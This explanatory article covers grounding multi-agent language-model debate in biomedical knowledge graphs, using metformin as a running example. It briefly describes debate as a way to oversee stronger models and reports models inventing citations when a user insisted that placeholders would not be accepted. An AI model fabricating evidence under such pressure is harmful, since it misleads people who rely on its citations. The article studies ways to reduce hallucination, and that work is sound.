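# Grounding AI agents in knowledge graphs before they debate scientific questions

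## What is grounded debate, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Grounded debate is a way of answering questions with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several models, or several copies of one, look up facts in an outside source and then argue about the answer using what they found. Each model is called an agent because it can take actions, such as running a search, as well as write text. Basing the debate on retrieved facts is meant to reduce how often the agents make facts up.

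For example, agents might be asked whether metformin, a common diabetes drug, could slow tumour growth. They first query a database of biomedical facts for entries on metformin, cancer and the links between them. They then debate using the results, perhaps with one agent arguing for the drug and another against it. Finally, the agents vote, or a judge, which can be a model or a person, reads the debate and decides. A judge might rule that the effect is plausible in cells but unproven in patients.

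The database is typically a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities with named relations between them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (metformin, activates, AMPK), where AMPK is an enzyme that responds to low energy in a cell. Two more triples might record that AMPK inhibits mTORC1, a protein complex, and that mTORC1 promotes cell growth. Together the three triples form a path, in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next. This path links the drug to cell growth, which matters for tumours. Retrieval means fetching such triples and paths from the graph. In *BioDisco* (2025), a system that proposes biomedical hypotheses, an agent named Explorer matches keywords to the graph's standard names, has a language model choose the entries that fit the context, and fetches the paths that start from them.

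A model that looks nothing up has only its parametric memory, which is what it can state from training alone. It can probably recall metformin's effect on AMPK, which appears in many papers, but it may answer just as fluently about an obscure protein in a rare disease without knowing the answer. A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact, such as "regulators have approved metformin for breast cancer". Confabulation is a subtler kind of hallucination, in which the model fills a gap or stretches the available evidence into a plausible account that the evidence does not support. An agent that read the path above and wrote that metformin shrinks tumours in patients by shutting down mTORC1 would be confabulating, because each link in the path is sound but none is about patients. Grounding is meant to address both kinds of error by giving a model external evidence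 and requiring its claims to rest on it.

### How often current models guess

The strongest models of late 2026 still hallucinate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in fields from law to engineering. Models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

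Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines that rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. So Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and wrong answers make up a smaller share of all its responses. A hypothetical model with the same rate that got 75 questions in 100 right would give about 15 wrong answers and would decline or partly answer the other 10. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 79%, answered a larger share of the questions correctly than Astra did.

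Rates differ widely between models. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have rates of 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% and the 59% are not directly comparable.

Part of the explanation is how developers score models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on a factual test. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini does slightly better,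 even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

Better scoring could teach a model to decline to answer more often. A refusal avoids a false statement, but someone who asked about metformin still doesn't have the fact they needed.

### Debate as a route to better answers

In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise or rebut them over several rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced debate as a remedy for factual errors. Each copy of a model first answers alone, then is repeatedly shown the other copies' answers and asked to update its own. Most of the paper's tests used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds.

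Debate raised accuracy on short biographies of 524 computer scientists from 66.0% for a single agent to 73.8%. A single agent that critiqued its own draft reached 68.3%. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, debate raised the score from 63.9% to 71.1%. Debate seems to work because copies of a model give different answers where the model is unsure, then correct or drop the points on which they differ.

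The biography result is weaker evidence about invented details than it first appears. Du and colleagues scored each biography against a list of reference facts from Wikipedia, with ChatGPT deciding whether the two were consistent. An invented detail unrelated to any of the reference facts did not lower the score, a limitation they acknowledge. They also had no majority-vote baseline for the factual tasks, so some of the gain may come simply from having several answers.

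The method has since spread quickly. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies gathered by July 2025, covering 151 distinct set-ups, and found no agreed definition of the method. Some researchers want the agents to reach a common answer, some do not require it, and some have the agents argue "tit for tat" before a judge. A judge appears in 38.4% of the set-ups, and an agent assigned to verify claims in only 6.0%. Motger and colleagues conclude that most designers followed convention rather than comparing arrangements systematically. In 81.5% of the set-ups, all the debaters run on the same underlying model, a convention that matters a good deal for factual questions.

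### Why debaters can agree on a falsehood

In the basic procedure, each agent draws only on its own parametric memory and on what the other agents wrote from theirs, so no facts come in from outside. Debate can spread a fact that is in one agent's memory, such as which enzyme metformin activates, but further rounds won't supply a fact that none of them has.

Du and colleagues report an apparent counterexample, in which the group sometimes reached the right answer even though every copy began with a wrong one. But the cases they illustrate are mathematics problems, where the question contains everything needed for the answer and one copy can catch a slip in another's working. Careful reasoning can't derive the target of an obscure drug from its name.

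Du and colleagues also noticed that when many copies of a model gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. They suggested using this resistance as a measure of the model's confidence. The resistance helps when the copies are right, but if training left all of them with the same false belief, none will challenge it. Du and colleagues did see debates converge on wrong answers, which the agents then affirmed with confidence.

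Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Pairs shared more errors when the models had the same developer or base architecture, or when both were accurate. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more often than chance. But the reason two models choose the same wrong option makes little difference to a debate between them.

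These were independent answers, and letting models communicate can make the overlap worse. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found this with three small open-weight models. It compared debates among three copies of each model with a control in which the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Debate beat a simple vote by about one percentage point in two of the models, and the gain in the third was smaller and inconclusive. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in the control. By one measure, the three debaters ended up counting as roughly one independent opinion.

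Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. In one of the models, 65.4% of the answers that changed during debate had already changed by this point, compared with 22.3% in the control. Much of the argument that follows looks like justification after the fact. Larger models may be harder to sway. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which small models were the most credulous.

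When debates fail, this is often how. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a manual review of 100 failed debates and attributes 65% of the errors to "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's false assumptions. In another 17% a correct answer came up and the final selection missed it. (The sample contains only failures, so it gives no estimate of how often debates go wrong.)

The usual remedy is to mix models. Du and colleagues tried this on 20 grade-school mathematics problems. Google's Bard solved 11, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two solved 17 in debate. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites one study in which mixing model families brought the largest gain, and another in which debate lowered accuracy when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Mixing can fill a gap that only some of the models have, but not one they all share, and the correlations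 that Kim and colleagues measured suggest that good models share many gaps.

The literature review in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) finds that debate is most useful when the agents are diverse and their critiques rest on explicit steps or facts. Grounding supplies facts that the agents would otherwise have to remember. Wang, Du and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Learning to Break* with passages from Wikipedia and Google. Grounding also lets agents challenge claims about subjects they don't know. For example, an agent with no knowledge of metformin can point out that no retrieved triple supports a claim about the drug, even when every other agent believes it.

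### Debate as a way to oversee stronger models

Debate also has an older purpose in AI research. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worried that AI systems might come to do work too difficult for people to check directly. They proposed training two agents to win a game in which they state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The test is whether a judge who knows less than the debaters ends up believing the right answer, whereas in Du and colleagues' procedure equals work towards a common answer and the test is whether that answer is more accurate.

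Irving and colleagues show why debate might work with an example about counting primes. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, a total the judge cannot count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Narrowing disputes this way could in theory let a judge limited to fairly quick (polynomial-time) computations settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many long games. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy and do not promise that real debates between trained models will achieve it.

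Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple model, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. They consider this condition essential, because two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

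A scientific dispute also needs to end with a claim the judge can check. The argument about metformin may narrow to whether the drug activates AMPK, which a judge who doesn't know biology cannot test. The judge can instead look it up in a knowledge graph that neither debater can edit. The comparison with pixels is imperfect because triples, unlike pixels, can be wrong, and a debater can pick true triples that mislead.

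*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the question of whether honesty still has an advantage outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements". Grounding makes more statements easy to check. But a judge must still decide whether a path in a graph supports a conclusion about patients, and both human and machine judges have weaknesses.

### Graph, debate and science together

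Few studies combine a knowledge graph, a debate and a scientific task. Most of the work Motger and colleagues reviewed concerns general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where correctness is easy to score. Knowledge graphs appear once in their overview of tasks, and in that case the debate is used to verify triples.

The existing systems most similar to grounded debate generate hypotheses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes one called SAGE, which ties hypotheses about biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or condition) to a knowledge graph and then uses debate to assess whether they are new, which does not establish that they are true. *RareAgent* (2025) is closer to the metformin example. A Proponent and a Skeptic argue about which existing drugs might treat a rare disease, and a supervising agent scores the hypotheses and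 interrupts when substantive new evidence stops arriving. The debaters build their graph of supporting and refuting evidence as they argue, so they do not argue from a fixed set of facts. There is little evidence on the full sequence, and researchers have mostly measured one or two of its parts.

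## How does an agent get facts out of a knowledge graph?

A language model can't usefully read a graph of several million facts at once, so an agent has to find the few relevant to its question. It chooses a graph, matches words in the question to entities in the graph, searches from those entities, discards most of the results and writes the rest as sentences. A mistake at any step can leave the debaters arguing from the wrong facts, often with no sign of the error in the retrieved text.

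Suppose an agent needs to find out whether metformin inhibits the protein complex mTORC1, and a small graph contains three relevant triples: (metformin, activates, AMPK), (AMPK, activates, TSC2) and (TSC2, inhibits, mTORC1). No triple links metformin to mTORC1 directly, so the agent has to find all three and combine them.

### Choosing the graph

The main biomedical graphs differ widely in size. Hetionet, from 2017, has about 47,000 entities and 2.25 million relations. PrimeKG, a 2023 graph organised around diseases, has about 129,000 entities and 4 million relations. SPOKE had about 27 million entities and 53 million relations when its developers described it in 2023. All three combine existing databases, so each fact is only as reliable as the database it came from.

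Experts curate some of those databases. KEGG contains hand-drawn maps of biological pathways, and Rhea contains biochemical reactions. UniProt covers proteins, with a reviewed section called Swiss-Prot and a far larger section of automatic annotations. *HypoKG* (2026), a test of biomedical hypothesis generation, takes its protein annotations from Swiss-Prot. Its graph has only 17,449 entities and 31,709 relations, all about human biochemistry. Such a graph may suit a question about enzymes better than a huge one, but it would be of little use for a question about clinical trials.

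A common mistake at this step is to pick a graph whose relations are too coarse for the question. PrimeKG records that a drug targets a protein and that two proteins interact, but not whether one protein activates or inhibits the other. The metformin path in PrimeKG would read roughly "metformin targets AMPK, AMPK interacts with TSC2, TSC2 interacts with mTORC1". An agent that concluded from this that metformin inhibits mTORC1 would have taken "inhibits" from its parametric memory, even though every entity in its answer came from the graph.

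More specific relations also leave a lot out. "Metformin activates AMPK" gives no dose, tissue or species, and it leaves out that metformin seems to act on AMPK largely indirectly, by disrupting the cell's energy supply. A Rhea entry records which substances a reaction turns into which, but not how fast the reaction runs or whether it happens in a particular kind of cell. A link between a gene and a disease may mean that mutations in the gene cause the disease, or only that the two are statistically associated.

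### Matching words to entities

Graphs usually give each entity an identifier. In Freebase, a general-knowledge graph that many of the experiments below use, the identifier for "Jamaican" is m.03_r3. The agent has to find the right identifier for a word. The system in *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) looks for an exact name first. If it finds none, it uses vector search, which represents names as lists of numbers and returns the closest. *LinkQ* (2024) has the model look up identifiers in the graph before it writes a query, so it doesn't have to recall them.

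"Metformin" will probably match an entry in the graph exactly, but "mTORC1" is riskier because it looks like both mTOR, an enzyme, and mTORC2, another complex that contains that enzyme. If the agent starts from the mTOR entry, the facts it retrieves may be true and on topic but concern the wrong complex. The database will report no error, and the only sign will be a slight difference between the name in the question and the name in the results. This is a good reason to show debaters the matched entry along with the facts.

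Scientific names are hard enough to match that some systems have separate components for them. MetaboT, which *kgsteward* (2026) describes, has one each for chemicals, groups of organisms and biological targets. It answered 83.7% of a 50-question test correctly, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o alone. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the name matching contributed.

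Many experiments skip the step of finding the starting entity in the graph. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Delegate or Pay*, give their agent the correct starting entity for every question, and the two earlier systems they compare it with were also given it. An agent that had to find the entity itself would presumably do worse.

### Writing a query

Once it has the entities, the agent can write a query in the graph's own language. *CypherBench* (2024) defines the task as taking a question and the graph's schema, which lists its types of entity and relation, and producing a query that runs and returns the answer. In Cypher, a widely used query language, round brackets stand for entities and arrows for relations:

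```
MATCH p = (d:Drug {name: "metformin"})-[*1..3]->(c:Complex {name: "mTORC1"})
RETURN p
```

This returns every path of one to three relations that leads from metformin to mTORC1. The small graph has one:

```
(metformin)-[ACTIVATES]->(AMPK)-[ACTIVATES]->(TSC2)-[INHIBITS]->(mTORC1)
```

A missing bracket would do little harm because, as *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) points out, the database rejects malformed queries and so returns no false data. Valid queries for the wrong thing are more troublesome. The most literal translation of the question is a search for a single INHIBITS relation from metformin to mTORC1, which returns nothing. A search that stops after two relations, or one with the arrow backwards, also returns nothing. The agent may then report that metformin does not inhibit mTORC1, when it has learned only that the graph contains no path matching its query.

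Pusch and Conrad (2024) addressed part of this problem in a question-answering system for PrimeKG. They added a checker that tests whether a generated query is valid in syntax and meaning before the system uses it. A check against the schema can catch an invented relation type or a relation pointing the wrong way, but it might not catch the literal query about metformin. If the graph also recorded that the drug rapamycin inhibits mTORC1, a search for a drug that inhibits a complex would fit the schema.

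Another approach is to have the agent build each query from small operations instead of writing it whole. Fassio, Gosmar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structured agentic retrieval over knowledge graphs with MCP and query containers*. They argue that free-form query generation is especially error-prone on complex, specialised schemas.

Generated queries have an advantage when the answer depends on a large part of the graph. For example, a database can count all the drugs that target a protein family in one operation. *CypherBench* notes that a search that fetches only the most similar entries typically can't handle an answer that depends on thousands of entities.

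OrchestRA, a drug-discovery system that Suzuki, Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) present in *Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team*, retrieves facts mainly by querying a knowledge graph. Its Biologist agent turns a request into a search plan, writes the plan as Cypher queries and runs them. The graph contains 147,814 entities and over 13.9 million relations, draws on 13 public databases and borrows from PrimeKG's design. It distinguishes a drug's approved uses from its off-label uses and contraindications. Without that distinction, an agent couldn't tell whether a link between a drug and a disease means that the drug treats the disease or that patients with the disease must avoid it.

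### Exploring one step at a time

An agent can also explore the graph one step at a time, looking at what surrounds an entity before deciding where to move next. The systems in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration* (2026) and *CARA* (2026) have two retrieval tools, one that searches the whole graph and one that lists an entity's neighbours. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that single steps are enough to reproduce any path in a graph, though the agent still has to choose the right steps.

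The agent would start at metformin, see the relation to AMPK, follow it, and continue through TSC2 to mTORC1. It would not need to know beforehand that the route has three relations. But metformin has many neighbours in a real graph, and an agent that follows "treats" to type 2 diabetes may never return to AMPK, leaving it with true facts that do not answer the question.

*DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit such detours by dividing the work among agents. One kind of agent surveys the immediate neighbours of entities across many databases, and another follows important entities through several steps. An orchestrating agent decides when to use each and adds the key findings to a graph as the search proceeds. The agents can also write code to query databases in bulk, and a single drug search can trigger lookups in KEGG, the drug-activity database ChEMBL and others.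 For metformin, the broad search might return AMPK among a dozen proteins, and the deep search would trace what AMPK does.

On medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, DeepEvidence scored 40.0%. Biomni, a general biomedical agent running on the same GPT-5 model, scored 20.0%, and GPT-5 with a literature search scored 3.3%. (These scores are all multiples of 1/30, so there may have been as few as 30 questions.) On LitQA2, a test of finding answers in research papers, DeepEvidence scored 80.0% and Biomni scored 32.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to deeper searching, but the systems also have different tools. Both tests measured correct answers rather than how often the systems invented claims.

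DeepEvidence queries databases that change over time, so the same query could return different facts next month. Anyone who wants agents to debate fixed evidence would have to save the results first.

### Debate on Graph

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible and Reliable Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*, include a discussion among agents as a step in the search. Their system, Debate on Graph, fetches the relations of the entity in the question. A model identifies which part of the question to resolve first and picks the single relation that fits it best. The system then fetches the matching triple, and the model checks whether it is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, three agents rewrite the question to remove the part just resolved, and the search moves on to the next entity.

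For metformin, the first triple would be (metformin, activates, AMPK). The agents might shorten the question to "Does activating AMPK inhibit mTORC1?" and, after the next triple, to "Does activating TSC2 inhibit mTORC1?", which the last triple answers. The model considers only one triple at a time, so relations it has already used can't distract it. But each rewritten question must preserve everything the model has learned so far. If metformin inhibited AMPK instead, the agents would have to ask about inhibiting AMPK, and missing this would reverse the final answer.

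One of the three agents proposes a simpler question, a critic suggests corrections, and a "linguist" checks the meaning and cuts leftover details. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about when a film starring Joe Anderson came out. After the graph has supplied the title *High Life*, the first agent proposes asking which notable films Anderson has acted in, which no longer asks about the release date. The critic turns this into a question about the release of *High Life*, and the linguist removes the mention of Anderson. The agents don't defend rival answers, so this is closer to joint editing than to the debates that Du and colleagues or Irving and colleagues studied. It also happens before the evidence is complete.

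With GPT-3.5, Debate on Graph correctly answered 78.2% of a sample of WebQuestions, compared with a published 54.5% for Think-on-Graph, an earlier system that follows several paths at once. On GrailQA, the scores were 77.8% and 68.7%. On CWQ, which has more complex questions, they were nearly equal at 58.2% and 57.1%. These three datasets cover general knowledge and a fourth covers films, but none tests science.

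About two thirds of the system's gain in accuracy required no discussion between agents. Ma and colleagues compared versions of the system with a baseline that collected all its triples before answering. Answering step by step, with only the first agent simplifying the question, raised accuracy by an average of 13.0 percentage points. Adding the critic and the linguist brought the gain to 19.6 points. Giving all three jobs to one agent produced a gain of only 9.3 points, which suggests that separate roles help. A single round of discussion was best on most datasets, and further rounds sometimes lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agents were swaying one another, as they do in ordinary debates.

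When they inspected failures by hand, they often found that the model had picked the wrong relation, perhaps because the entity had so many. The system also undermines grounding when it reaches its step limit without an answer, because the model then falls back on parametric memory. Unless the system labels these answers, a reader can't distinguish them from answers based on a triple.

### Building an interface for each question

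Writing queries and exploring the graph are both easier when the model knows the names used in the graph. One graph may use ACTIVATES where another has "positively regulates", and a query with the wrong name finds nothing. *ArcRAG* (Pasquali, 2026) looks up the names for each question by collecting the entity types, relations and properties within reach of the entities in the question. It uses this short description to plan a route of several steps, runs it as Cypher and repairs queries that fail.

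The description would show that metformin's only outgoing relation is ACTIVATES, so the model would be unlikely to search for a direct INHIBITS relation. It could still follow a misleading path through existing relations.

Pasquali tested whether ArcRAG depends on a particular kind of graph by building two graphs from each of three collections of question-answering texts. One had a closed set of relations and the other had relations in free text. With the retriever's settings unchanged, ArcRAG stayed effective on both kinds, although accuracy still depended on how the graph was made. This is encouraging for science, where databases use many different schemas, but the tests used general-knowledge questions.

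*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) gives the agent even more freedom by storing the entire graph as files and letting the agent write and revise its own search code. The agent is no longer limited to a fixed set of tools, but a bug in its code could drop or mix up facts without any error message.

### How much of the graph to read

Giving an agent more facts can make its answers worse. In Graph Agent, a 2023 system for reasoning over graphs, accuracy fell from 0.89 when the model received an entity's immediate neighbours to 0.77 when it received everything within three steps. If every entity had 100 neighbours, three steps could reach a million entities. But mTORC1 is three steps from metformin, so an agent restricted to metformin's immediate neighbours would never find it. The agent needs to follow a path of several steps without also retrieving everything connected to that path.

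Drastic pruning is a poor way to get facts out of a knowledge graph. Terrenzi and Ayvaz ran three methods with the same language model, graph and questions. Think-on-Graph, which keeps at most three relations and three entities at each step, scored 54.7% on CWQ. Search-on-Graph, which lets the model read almost everything around an entity, scored 79.4%, but the model read about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with about 9,000 for Think-on-Graph. If pruning removed the triple linking AMPK to TSC2, the trail from metformin would stop at AMPK, and the debaters would have no way of knowing that the graph continues to TSC2.

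Their own agent passes the reading to a smaller "decision model", which chooses among options and writes no text. To find the head coach of the football club Inter Milan, the decision model picks the manager relation from 199 relations, narrows 73 manager records to 3 and selects the most recent. The main model directs the search and sees only short summaries. This agent scored 81.6% on CWQ. Its main model read about 11,000 tokens per question, and the decision model read another 25,000.

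The agent still does worse when results are large. On CWQ it answered 85% of questions correctly when every set of results had at most five rows, but only 42% when any set had more than 500. Some of those large sets came from the agent's own mistakes, so size isn't the only cause. The experiments suggest that current models can handle far more of a graph than Graph Agent's results imply, provided that something sorts the facts. But all the questions drew on Freebase, and choosing the right football manager is easier than choosing the relevant protein interactions from hundreds.

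### Putting triples into words

The path from the small graph could become three sentences: "Metformin activates AMPK. AMPK activates TSC2. TSC2 inhibits mTORC1." It could also become one: "Metformin inhibits mTORC1 by activating AMPK and TSC2." The single sentence reads better, but it adds a conclusion that no triple contains. The debaters should be able to question this inference, even though it is reasonable, and they probably won't if it is labelled as retrieved evidence.

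The direction of a relation is also easy to lose. Debate on Graph puts a tilde before a relation that it reads backwards, as in (Joe Anderson, ~starred_actors, High Life). Without the tilde, the triple would mean that High Life starred in Joe Anderson. That mistake is easy to spot, but a reversed relation between two proteins is much less obvious.

Some databases return codes that the agent must interpret itself. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) reports such a case with KEGG, whose programming interface lacks some of the analysis tools on its website. An agent had to judge whether a biological module, a set of genes that work together, was complete. It retrieved the correct data and understood that commas in the module's definition separate alternatives, but wrongly concluded that a missing gene within a group never makes a module incomplete.

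Wording also affects how well a model uses the facts. G-Retriever gives its model part of a graph both as a numerical encoding and in words, and *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing the words lowered accuracy. However, *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) found that triples made worse debate material than the same amount of original text, so they may not be the best form for debaters.

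### Can a traceable query be "hallucination-free"?

Suzuki and colleagues call OrchestRA's search for drug targets "hallucination-free" because its answers come from paths through a graph that physicians and pharmacists have checked. A recorded query is useful because anyone with the same version of the graph can rerun it and confirm that the path is there, and because the results can't include a protein that the graph does not contain.

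The guarantee covers the query's results, not what the agent writes about them. For example, Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent can't submit an answer unless the answer occurs in a fact it cites, but nothing checks the accompanying text against the cited facts. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a triple is true or that the query matched the question.

Suzuki and colleagues support their description with a case study on pancreatic cancer. OrchestRA ranked KRAS, a well-established cancer gene, because the graph linked it directly to the disease. When the researchers asked for candidates without approved therapies, it proposed the protein PALLD, which it reached through related conditions such as familial pancreatic carcinoma. That path shows an association, but it doesn't show that a drug acting on PALLD would help patients. The query also can't establish that no approved therapy exists, because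 it would give the same result if the graph were missing one.

In a second case study, on diabetes, OrchestRA chose the protein HNF1B as a target and designed a molecule to bind to it. People with only one working copy of the HNF1B gene can develop an inherited form of diabetes because they have too little of the protein's activity. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the molecule might inhibit HNF1B's binding to DNA or stabilise the complex it forms. Inhibition would presumably make that form of diabetes worse. The link between HNF1B and diabetes is real and traceable, but it does not show whether a drug should raise or lower the protein's activity.

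## How does retrieving evidence before a debate leave less room for invented claims?

An agent that argues from memory can invent a plausible claim, and its opponents can only compare it with their own memories. If the agents retrieve evidence first and have to cite it, they have less need to guess, and their opponents can check each claim against the cited evidence. The protocol below combines steps researchers have used in several systems.

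1. Query the knowledge graph, give each retrieved triple an identifier, and save the triples as an evidence snapshot that nobody can change during the debate.
2. Have each agent select the triples that bear on the question before it speaks, or report that it found none.
3. Require an identifier for every factual claim in the agents' opening statements.
4. Look up each identifier in the snapshot, and mark any claim that has no identifier, cites one that doesn't exist, or cites a triple about something else.
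5. Let the agents read the marked statements and rebut or revise them, with the same check on every new claim.
6. Have the judge decide with the snapshot and the marks in view.

In *Learning to Break*, Wang and colleagues had debaters choose up to three items from a shared pool before each turn. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes an agent that returns the identifiers of the triples behind each claim. Another part of that system flags recommendations that lack these identifiers.

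An ordinary program can do much of the checking. *PaperClaw* (2026), which presents a system for writing research papers, describes a validator that looks up every reference by identifier and by title, then labels it verified, mismatched, not found or unknown. Debaters' arguments can't change the result of such a program, but the program can't check whether a triple justifies the conclusion an agent draws from it.

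Agents should retrieve evidence before they debate. Batra and colleagues found that agents can change their answers as soon as they read one another's messages, and an agent that searches only after that may look for support for a view it has already adopted.

### What changes when the evidence comes first

Most directly, retrieval replaces guesses with facts. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives some idea of the size of this effect. Its three agents search for evidence and debate whether a claim is true. The researchers measured how well the agents spotted false claims using F1, a 0-to-1 score that combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall (the share of false claims that the agents flagged). On one dataset, the full system scored 0.67, compared with 0.61 without debate and 0.48 without search, so search contributed more than debate did. However, the agents were judging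 other people's claims, which is a different task from making their own.

Forcing the agents to search before they spoke, rather than letting them decide whether to search, improved the detection of false claims on two datasets and worsened it on three.

Retrieval also gives the agents shared premises. Wang and colleagues use the term "cognitive islands" for agents with limited and different knowledge, which may keep wrong views or abandon right ones. If one agent remembers that metformin activates AMPK and another remembers that it inhibits AMPK, they could argue for several rounds without settling it. If both have read the triple stating that metformin activates AMPK, they can move on to what the activation implies. The judge may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, even though agents citing the same triple have only one piece of evidence.

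Opponents can also look up a claim. If an agent asserts that metformin acts directly on TSC2, an opponent can read the cited triples and point out that AMPK comes in between.

Finally, retrieving evidence first makes unsupported claims visible. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tested this without a debate. They gave two OpenAI models four real papers and asked for a literature review covering six topics, with at least one citation for each. The papers had nothing on two of the topics. When the models were allowed to cite anything they knew, they never acknowledged a gap. GPT-5.2 fabricated 25.2% of its citations, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini filled the gaps with confident, uncited prose.

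Jha and colleagues then told the models to cite only the four papers and to insert a placeholder where the papers didn't support a claim. The models stopped fabricating citations and flagged 88 of the 90 gaps. The scoring tested whether each citation was genuine, but not whether the cited paper supported the sentence.

The rule was less effective when a user insisted that the editor would not accept placeholders. Under that pressure, GPT-4o-mini supplied an invented or forbidden citation for 26 of 36 gaps, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. An opponent that keeps demanding evidence could put similar pressure on a debater, which is a good reason to check identifiers in every round, not just the opening statements.

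### Why fix the evidence?

A saved snapshot lets researchers rerun a debate on the same evidence. If they change the number of agents and the answer changes too, they know a database update wasn't the cause. In *Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues stored collections of papers for this purpose, although they gave their two debaters different papers.

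The models' wording can still vary. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced exactly the same text 88.4% of the time when run twice on identical prompts. Accuracy hardly changed, with 115 correct answers in one set of 147 runs and 114 in the other. Researchers comparing two debate designs should therefore run each several times, even with a fixed snapshot.

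Debaters need equal access to evidence for fairness as well as accuracy. If one can search a private database, its opponent can't check what it cites, and the judge may favor it for having better access rather than a better argument. Giving both agents the same snapshot of the knowledge graph prevents this, though they may still select different triples from it.

A snapshot also protects the debate from changes to its sources. Fasolino altered passages after the system had retrieved them, for example by swapping a place name, and measured how many previously correct answers stopped being correct. The share was 0.4% when no passage changed, 35.7% when one of the three changed and 72.0% when all three did. In some of these cases, the system refused to answer. The test used only 37 distinct questions and one small model, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger systems. The debate's organisers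 can detect such changes by recording a checksum, a short code computed from the snapshot's contents, and recomputing it before the judge decides.

The main drawback of using a saved snapshot is that agents can't add new evidence during the debate. The argument about metformin might turn to whether the drug reaches a high enough concentration inside a tumour, which nobody thought to ask at the start. If the snapshot has nothing on this, the agents have to leave the question open or guess, unless the organisers allow further searches. A snapshot also goes out of date, so one saved in January will still contain a finding retracted in February.

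Fixing the evidence also gives the first query a great deal of influence. If each agent ran its own search, one might find a fact that the others missed. With a single snapshot, an omission affects every agent and recurs in every rerun, so ten identical verdicts may be weaker confirmation than they seem.

### Four claims about metformin

Suppose the agents are debating metformin using a snapshot of the small graph from the previous section. Its three triples are labeled T1 (metformin, activates, AMPK), T2 (AMPK, activates, TSC2) and T3 (TSC2, inhibits, mTORC1). During the debate, the agents make four claims.

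| Claim | Evidence cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin activates AMPK. | T1 | Matches the triple |
| Metformin lengthens human life by inhibiting mTORC1. | T1, T2, T3 | Passes, because the triples exist and name the drug and the complex |
| A clinical trial found that metformin halves deaths from breast cancer. | T9 | Fails, because the snapshot has no T9 |
| Metformin can also inhibit mTORC1 without AMPK. | None | Fails, because the claim has no identifier |

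An opponent can still ask about the dose or cell type behind the AMPK claim, but has no grounds for saying the speaker made the claim up.

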